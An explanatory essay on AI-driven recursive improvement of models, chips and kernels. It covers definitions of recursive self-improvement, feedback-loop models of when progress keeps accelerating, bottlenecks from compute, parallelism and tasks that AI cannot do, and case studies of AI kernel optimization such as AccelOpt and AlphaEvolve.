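# AI-driven recursive improvement of computing hardware and code: how it would work, how to measure it and how to forecast it

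## What recursive improvement of hardware and code means

Recursive improvement of artificial intelligence is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. They can improve software, meaning the code and methods that use chips and data to produce a working model, or hardware, meaning the design and manufacture of the chips. AI systems already do part of this work. Researchers disagree about how far the process can sustain itself, partly because they use one phrase to mean several things.

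### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of recursive improvement its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage in *The Singularity* (2010).

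Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had already included hardware in the argument. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, explain to it how it had been built, and then have it work on a successor that was bigger and "far more economical". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought this unlikely.

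Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument needs a further premise. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would only approach about 21%.

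Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that two years of design work double the speed of processors, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The second doubling would then take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, without any designer becoming more intelligent. Chalmers notes that infinitely many doublings are physically impossible. The calculation also holds only if all the work is thinking, and faster thinking by the designers would not speed up the construction of a chip factory.

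### What goes into a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. A training program adjusts them, often over weeks or months, until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. The company then runs the finished model for its users, a step called inference. Both steps need many AI chips, and the chips need kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Kernels written for one maker's chips can't simply be reused on another's. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that moving to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months of work. When the company first tried chips from AMD, its model Mythos got Claude running on them in three days, and Claude ported or wrote almost all the kernels.

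Training methods include the model's structure, the choice of data and the rules for adjusting the model's parameters. Companies can seldom predict from theory which changes will help, so they test them, usually on a smaller scale first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

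People have to steer this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides it into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and finds that OpenAI's researchers handed more of every kind of work to AI agents between January and August 2026. The agents' largest category in January was research and infrastructure code, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output in August. AI can therefore take over much of the building and running while people still make most of the decisions. The definitions below differ partly on whether that counts as recursive improvement.

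### One phrase, at least three meanings

The process is usually called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. In a note, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, find that people agree the phrase refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. People disagree about how much feedback is needed for the term to apply.

Some people count any feedback as recursive improvement. METR's researchers put the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong in this group, and Willison uses a similar definition on his blog, in which AI systems "help train their successors".

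Others use the term only for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction does not wear the process down. He thinks models are becoming central to AI development but that the last two conditions will not be met, because agents working in parallel repeat one another and people still ration computing power.

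The third meaning is full autonomy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the phrase for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet".

Even one author can use the term in several of these senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist", autonomous version from a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and compounds. Clark uses the term much more loosely in *Import AI 482*, where he writes that a benchmark for AI-written kernels on Huawei chips will help China do "its own form of RSI". A company's usage can vary too. OpenAI saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), and wrote in September that it did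 not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. These statements are compatible only because the phrase means something different in each.

Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. An AI system might design its successor with no human help but take as long as people did. Or progress might accelerate for years while people still chose every research direction.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore give up the phrase as a technical term and define four others.

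| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow | Whether anything accelerates; most technologies arguably have such loops |
| Automatability of research | AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies actually replace their researchers |
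| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | How closely a physical process could approach this |

An AI system that matches a good researcher at a hundred times the price does not make research automatable in this sense. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a company whose progress speeds up while its stock of chips multiplies has not shown that the acceleration sustains itself. Whether the acceleration could sustain itself depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

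The last definition is far stricter than Good's. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good used "explosive" to mean only much faster than any science had ever advanced. Growth can keep accelerating forever while output remains finite on every date. Economists distinguish this from growth that makes output infinite within a finite time.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI can feed back into AI by several routes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three.

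In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and code, so the same chips produce better AI. In one small example, Anthropic regularly gives new Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. The average speed-up Anthropic reports rose from about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. To close the loop, gains like these have to reach the code that trains the next Claude, which is far larger and which engineers have already optimized.

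In the chip technology loop, AI makes chips better while the number of factories stays the same. Forethought's central example is AI doing all the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the manufacturing machines. For example, an AI system might find a circuit design that performs more operations per second. Developers then train the next model on chips with that design and use the model to work on the next design.

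In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips produced. For example, robots could mine the raw materials and build and operate the chip factories. More chips make it possible to train better AI, which then designs better robots.

Even if a kernel is closely fitted to a new AMD chip, writing it belongs to the first loop, software, rather than the second, because the chip has not changed. Forethought expects AI to take over software first, because the work is entirely virtual, and chip production last, because it needs advanced robotics. The delays lengthen in the same order. Because the loops add to one another, a software loop too weak to sustain an acceleration alone might sustain one if chips are also improving.

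### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Comparing gains in code with gains in chips requires a common unit. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model took 100 units of compute to train last year and an equally capable one takes 25 now, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. By their figures, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

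Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company rewrites its training code so that a given model needs half the chip time, and replaces its chips with the same number of new ones that work three times as fast. Its effective compute is now 2 × 3 = 6 times what it was. A training run that took 60 days now takes 10, or the company can use the 60 days to train a model that would previously have needed 360.

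The gains multiply only if the code gain carries over to the new chips and applies to the whole training run, not just one step. There is also a risk of counting the same gain twice. Researchers often measure compute in arithmetic operations. By that measure, a faster kernel increases the physical compute a chip delivers but doesn't change algorithmic efficiency, because it performs the same operations in less time. A better training method improves algorithmic efficiency by reducing the number of operations needed.

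A more serious difficulty is that some improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, rises 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If that is right, better methods on a fixed stock of chips may achieve less than the simple product implies, which counts against the software loop in particular.

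Six times the effective compute also does not make a model six times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a sixfold rise adds about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

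### Contribution, speed-up and compounding

In public debate about recursive improvement, people often conflate three claims: that AI does some of the work of AI research, that it speeds the research up, and that the speed-up compounds, meaning each generation of AI speeds up development of the next by enough to keep progress accelerating.

There is plenty of evidence that AI does a large share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. These figures don't measure the speed of research, because AI may be writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, or something else may be holding research back. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

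A speed-up is measured against what the same people would have done without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and self-reports are weak evidence, but there was very likely some speed-up.

AI can speed up research without the speedup compounding. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to double its algorithmic efficiency, and AI then doubles the speed of its research. The next doubling takes six months. If later models help no more than this one, and ideas get no harder to find, every further doubling also takes six months, so progress is twice as fast as before but steady. If the gains compounded, doublings would take six months, then five, then four, with the same staff and chips. If ideas get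 harder to find, the laboratory might need ever better AI just to keep doubling its efficiency every six months.

Favaro and Clark treat the second claim as if it established the third. They argue that even if Claude never acquires good judgement about which research to pursue, their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person will steer far more work. But steering more work is a speed-up with a limit. If choosing directions takes 5% of the original effort and humans still do it, completing everything else instantly would make the whole process only twenty times faster.

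To show that improvement compounds, researchers would have to measure how much each new model adds to research output and how much that research adds to the next model, after accounting for growth in staff and computing power. In a rough attempt at this, Cunningham and colleagues model acceleration as self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's fourfold figure, taken at face value and spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain both numbers are, and they think the return per point has been rising.

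## When a feedback loop keeps speeding itself up

AI progress keeps accelerating only if better AI adds research effort faster than new improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this comparison to one number, the combined strength of every route by which a gain in efficiency leads to further gains. If that number is above one, the loop accelerates without extra people or chips.

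### Research by people alone

The derivation starts from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of human research labour, and dA/dt the amount by which A rises in a year. A common version of the model is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most one, because people working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

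The exponents are elasticities, so a 1% rise in A changes the yearly improvement by about (1−β)%. If 1−β is 0.4, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency makes 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 times as much improvement per year. But the base has also doubled, so the growth rate falls by about a third unless the laboratory keeps hiring.

With a fixed staff, progress would accelerate only if this elasticity were above one, meaning that past discoveries made new ones much easier. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct effect of past discoveries is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

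### Adding AI to the research staff

Suppose AI capability, C, also contributes to research. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, which we hold fixed for now. A gain in efficiency then affects later improvement both directly, as in Jones's model, and by producing a more capable AI system that does more research.

The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength is the sum over all paths. For a self-sustaining acceleration,

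(effect of efficiency on its own improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1

In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.4, as before. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.4%, so the path through AI has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of 2^1.2 = 2.3. That is more than efficiency itself rose, so the growth rate goes up by 15%.

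The threshold is one because the loop keeps speeding up only if the yearly improvement grows faster than efficiency itself. The table shows the three cases for a laboratory whose first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months.

| Total strength | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |
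| 1.0 | None | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | Rises by 15% | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

A feedback strength of exactly one gives ordinary exponential growth, but any small change in the strength makes growth speed up or slow down over time. Below one, progress continues at a falling growth rate, though feedback still helps a great deal. With only the direct effect of 0.4, each doubling would take 52% longer than the one before, compared with 15% longer at a total strength of 0.8.

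If the total stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the strengths to stay constant, and they stress that an acceleration today need not continue, but they think even a temporary one would be notable.

Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition shows how strong the path through AI must be. In the example, it must exceed 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and its strength of 0.8 is 1.33 times that minimum. The threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point comes from putting rough present-day figures into this ratio.

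### Why delay matters

The formulas so far treat feedback as instant. But a company must test a better training method, train a model with it and put that model to work before the gain helps further research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay.

Burtsev describes the feedback with a reproduction number, R, similar to the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic. It is the realised gain divided by the rate at which progress gets harder:

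R = χ × a / σ

The gain a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If half of the gain is lost because AI-written changes fail their tests or never get into the next model, χ is 0.5. People can stay in the loop without lowering χ much, provided they check and integrate the work efficiently. With capability on a logarithmic scale, R is the ratio that was 1.33 in the example above.

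The delay does not affect whether R is above one. It limits how fast the amplification can go. Imagine a small extra improvement on top of what a company would have achieved anyway. When research is very fast, so that waiting for the next system takes up most of the time, the extra gain comes back R times as large after each delay. Its growth rate is then

ln R / delay

For R = 1.5, ln R is about 0.405. With a delay of three months, the growth rate is 0.405 / 0.25, or about 1.6 a year. The gain goes round the loop four times a year and grows about fivefold, since 1.5⁴ ≈ 5. With a delay of two years, the rate is about 0.2 a year, and the gain grows by about 22% a year.

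These rates are upper limits, and when research is slower, other factors also affect the rate. Suppose that without feedback a head start would shrink at a rate of one a year, because whoever is ahead faces harder problems. With R still at 1.5, Burtsev's equation then gives rates of about 0.37 a year for the three-month delay and 0.14 for the two-year delay, so cutting the delay to an eighth makes the amplification less than three times as fast.

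In this model, extra staff or compute can speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop amplifies itself. A loop that has only just passed R = 1 may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

R can also fall back below one as a research approach nears its limit, because σ rises and eventually outweighs any fixed gain. In Burtsev's simulations of this, AI without feedback takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit and 96 years to get 80% of the way. Feedback that never lifts R above one cuts these times to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback Burtsev tries cuts them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. The feedback strengths are illustrative and not based on data, but the simulations show that feedback can save decades even if R never rises above one.

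Delay can also prevent capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For example, if each trip adds the square of current capability, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

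The loop could reach infinity only if the time for each trip around it shrank towards zero quickly enough, as it does in Solomonoff's example of processors that design faster processors. Ord thinks real loops are highly unlikely to do this. The eight-year limit in the example above therefore comes from leaving out the delay, though the acceleration before that date could still be real.

### Coupling code and hardware

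The same condition can be extended to code and hardware together, to show when two feedback loops that are each too weak to keep speeding up alone can do so in combination.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models research as a network in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

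This small example, with invented numbers, shows how the coupling works. Each number is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in the row rises when the quality in the column rises by 1%.

| | Code 1% better | Hardware 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in code | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Yearly improvement in hardware | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Alone, the code loop has a strength of 0.8 and the hardware loop 0.6, so each would slow down. For a network to keep speeding up, the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies change, has to exceed one. Here it is 0.7 + √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 1.02, so the two loops together would keep speeding up.

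To check this result, suppose code gets 7% better and hardware 5% better. The yearly improvement in code rises by 0.8 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1%, and the yearly improvement in hardware by 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.1%. Each yearly improvement rises by a slightly larger percentage than the quality it adds to, so both growth rates rise by about 0.1%. If code gets 7% better but hardware stays the same, the yearly improvement in code rises by only 5.6%, so its growth rate falls.

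This system barely accelerates. Each doubling of code quality raises the growth rate by about 1%, so progress would take about 70 doublings to become twice as fast. If one of the two cross-links were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. Delay would slow progress further, because a new chip takes much longer than a new kernel to reach researchers.

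The calibrated simulation by Davidson and colleagues gives a far more dramatic result. It assumes that AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. With the model fitted to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite in finite time, within six years. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, the six-year figure is not a forecast of when a singularity would occur. If Ord is right about delay, growth would not become infinite at all. Even so, the simulation suggests that a little automation outside software could add a lot to growth.

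The economic loop can also work through company finances. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could sustain acceleration even if algorithms didn't improve. They think this is clearly already happening in AI companies. However, outside investment still pays for most of these companies' spending, and the compute it buys comes from outside the loop.

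The same mathematics applies to a network of companies. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three research groups each have a reproduction number below one, but they share their advances freely and the network's reproduction number rises above one. Acceleration could therefore begin across the field even if no single company could sustain it alone.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Most objections to the condition concern the link from AI capability to research. The link may be strong today but weaken as AI labour becomes plentiful and something else runs short, perhaps human labour for the tasks that AI still can't do.

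In many models, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold over what the human staff could achieve alone, given the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes between tasks. Automating a larger share of tasks without improving efficiency doesn't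 sustain the acceleration either, because the same compute has to cover more and more work.

In this model, AI never automates every task, but progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. When Tadepalli fits the model to recent progress, capability exceeds its threshold by a wide margin and efficiency barely exceeds its own, and acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

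### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory that got a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips might end up with a long queue of untested proposals, or its researchers might design much better experiments and need fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to find out how well research compute and staff can substitute for each other, using the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compare the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and staff can substitute for each other.

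The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and compute. If it is above one, AI labour can make up for scarce compute, and the path through AI keeps its strength. If it is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the available compute, and the path through AI shrinks to zero, leaving only the direct effect in Jones's model. The loop could then accelerate only if a fixed human staff could already have made it accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

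The two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute contradict each other. Using the raw amount of research compute gives 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes. Using the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive relative to wages.

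I have some doubt about the more optimistic figure, because adding the size of the training runs to the regression made a large difference. It should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the pessimistic figure are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments suggests a very different ratio. I would not put much weight on either elasticity.

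The main reply is that AI may get better at choosing experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, skill at learning from small experiments changes the condition only if that skill keeps improving. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, and treats better judgement as equivalent to more experimental compute. It estimates that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 ECI points.

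In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development, better judgement alone makes research accelerate without limit in 88% of simulations at that rate, compared with 51% at a rate of about one doubling per 8 points. The 88% estimate is fragile because *TasteVal* measures only some components of judgement and assumes that the recent rate continues. Improving judgement still matters because it strengthens the feedback loop at the point where scarce compute would weaken it.

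A fixed stock of chips could also limit how much the discoveries raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough training compute to exploit them. They also suggest that past progress may exaggerate the problem, because developers expected to have more compute every year and so had little incentive to look for methods that work well without it.

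### Limits on working in parallel

The usual empirical case for a software-driven acceleration compares how fast AI software is improving with how fast the research effort behind it is growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the software is probably improving faster.

In Jones's model, steady progress requires λ times the growth of research effort to equal β times the growth of efficiency. If efficiency grows faster than effort, λ must be larger than β. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, the total strength of the feedback is (1−β) + λ, which is above one whenever λ is larger than β.

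In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that Jones's model omits a limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. The model allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of progress, whether there were a thousand of them or a trillion to begin with. Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

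AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. The available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work together at any time, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

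The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology as a whole, Trammell expects a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing lasting acceleration. We can't use past growth rates to tell which case applies, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint.

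AI researchers have some advantages over people here. Copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. This could greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase would only postpone the limit. AI researchers could also become more intelligent instead of more numerous, which would avoid much of the problem. Copies of one model now tend to share the same biases, but developers may eventually be able to make teams of AI agents more varied than human teams.

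Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and sees the limit mainly as a reason to doubt forecasts of when it will happen. The article proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and researchers measure their progress over a fixed period. This could show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The fixed period matters because the problem itself gets harder over a long project, and that effect would be difficult to separate from poor coordination.

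### Temporary spurts

AI may also speed up one part of model development and leave another untouched. Suppose a training run needs two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes the run 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. The other process still uses 50 units, so the run can't become quite twice as efficient, however much AI improves the first.

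Cunningham and colleagues express this as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where AI improves only A₂. The strength of the link from A₂ to overall efficiency equals that process's share of total cost. In the example, this share falls from 50% to 9% after the tenfold improvement and to 1% after the hundredfold one. A loop that starts with a total strength above one therefore drops below one, producing a growth spurt.

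A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It is much easier to test whether a model runs faster than whether a new model structure is better. Early gains may therefore come quickly in the parts of the work that soon matter least.

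Progress may speed up again after a spurt, because AI may learn to improve the other process too. A company would have good reason to direct AI at that process, since it accounts for 91% of the cost after the tenfold improvement. New methods can also raise the limits, which in Burtsev's model can produce several separate bursts of amplification. Cunningham and colleagues add that a system built for narrow optimization might discover something much more widely useful, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

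## AI that makes existing computations run faster

It is easy to check whether a program runs faster and still gives the same output, so speeding up programs is one of the easier parts of AI research to automate. Most of this work concerns kernels. In some tests, the best AI agents now write faster kernels than expert engineers, and Google has used AI-written code to shorten the training of its Gemini models. But each kernel accounts for only part of a training run, so the whole run speeds up much less than the kernel does. Many reported speed-ups also shrink or disappear when researchers measure them against better code.

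### How agents speed up a kernel

An engineer or an AI agent first profiles the kernel, which means running it with tools that record how the running time is spent. The profile might show that the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The agent rewrites the code to reduce the waiting, runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, and checks that the outputs agree to within a small rounding error. It then times the new version and, if it is faster, profiles it to look for the next improvement.

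Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *AccelOpt*, a system of agents that does this for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. In one case the profile showed heavy memory traffic and very little useful arithmetic. The kernel was rearranging the same block of data on each of the 16 passes through a loop. The agents moved this step out of the loop, so the kernel did it once and reused the result.

AccelOpt repeats the cycle on a large scale. Each round starts from the six best kernels so far. One model proposes twelve plans for each kernel, and a second model tries to implement each plan twice, which gives up to 144 new kernels. After 16 rounds, the system has tried more than 2,000 kernels for a single problem. A third model writes short notes on which changes made a kernel faster or slower, and the planning model reads them in later rounds.

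Zhang and colleagues call the system "self-improving" because of these notes, though the improvement is modest. The notes made the search about 16% cheaper but didn't make the final kernels significantly faster. They also apply to one problem at a time, and the underlying models don't change.

AI agents that optimize GPU kernels spend much of their time testing code. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) timed one agent at NVIDIA through 40 attempts at a kernel. Compiling, running and profiling the code took 79% of the time. The language model took the other 21%, so even an infinitely fast model would have shortened that run by only about a fifth.

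Developing kernels faster could still matter a great deal when a new chip comes out. NVIDIA released its H100 chip in 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, engineers needed about a year to get kernels for attention (the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another) to 37% of the chip's peak speed, and another year to approach 85%. If agents could do this in weeks, AI companies would benefit from new hardware much sooner.

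### The ceiling set by the hardware

A kernel has to move data to and from memory and do arithmetic on it. A chip can do both at the same time, so the shortest possible running time is whichever of the two takes longer:

minimum time = max(data moved / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic speed)

The roofline model estimates a kernel's minimum running time as the longer of the time needed to move its data and the time needed to do its arithmetic. Suppose a kernel must move 8 gigabytes of data and perform 1 trillion operations, on a chip that can move 4 terabytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations each second. Moving the data takes 2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1, so the kernel needs at least 2 milliseconds. If it currently takes 4, it can become at most twice as fast. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth would have the same 2-millisecond minimum.

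Zhang and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 14 kernels from real language-model workloads. AccelOpt raised the kernels' average speed from 49% to 61% of the ceiling on Trainium 1, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. A kernel at 61% can still become about 1.6 times as fast, but the last gains are hard to get. On one kernel, the agents stopped making progress after the seventh round, at about 82% of peak, though they were still trying quite different changes.

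The ceiling applies only to one way of computing the result. One test problem in *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes from Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The simple version of the program updates a large rectangular matrix five times. A mathematically equivalent version does most of its calculations on smaller square matrices and returns to the large one only twice. Kernels written by three AI models ran in less than the minimum time that Li and colleagues had calculated from the simple version. A better algorithm can therefore raise the ceiling, and agents sometimes find or implement one.

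### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented case of an AI system speeding up the training of the models it runs on. In the method described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step, it picks one program as a parent and shows it to a Gemini model along with other earlier attempts. The model proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve applies them and scores the result. Successful programs go into the database and can become parents in later steps.

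The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. New programs had to pass tests that needed little computation before AlphaEvolve ran more demanding ones. The database was designed to keep a variety of approaches as well as the highest-scoring programs, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to a better program later.

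Novikov and colleagues used two mathematical problems to test which parts of AlphaEvolve matter. Repeatedly asking the model to improve the original program worked less well than building on earlier successes. On one of the problems, using only a small model also gave worse results. Better Gemini models should therefore improve AlphaEvolve's results, which is one of the links a feedback loop needs.

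The most relevant application of AlphaEvolve was to a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules and timed them on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It couldn't introduce errors into the multiplication, because it changed only how the kernel divided the work. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for the final test.

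The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rules and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months. In a separate project, AlphaEvolve found a 32% speedup for an attention kernel used to run a model for users.

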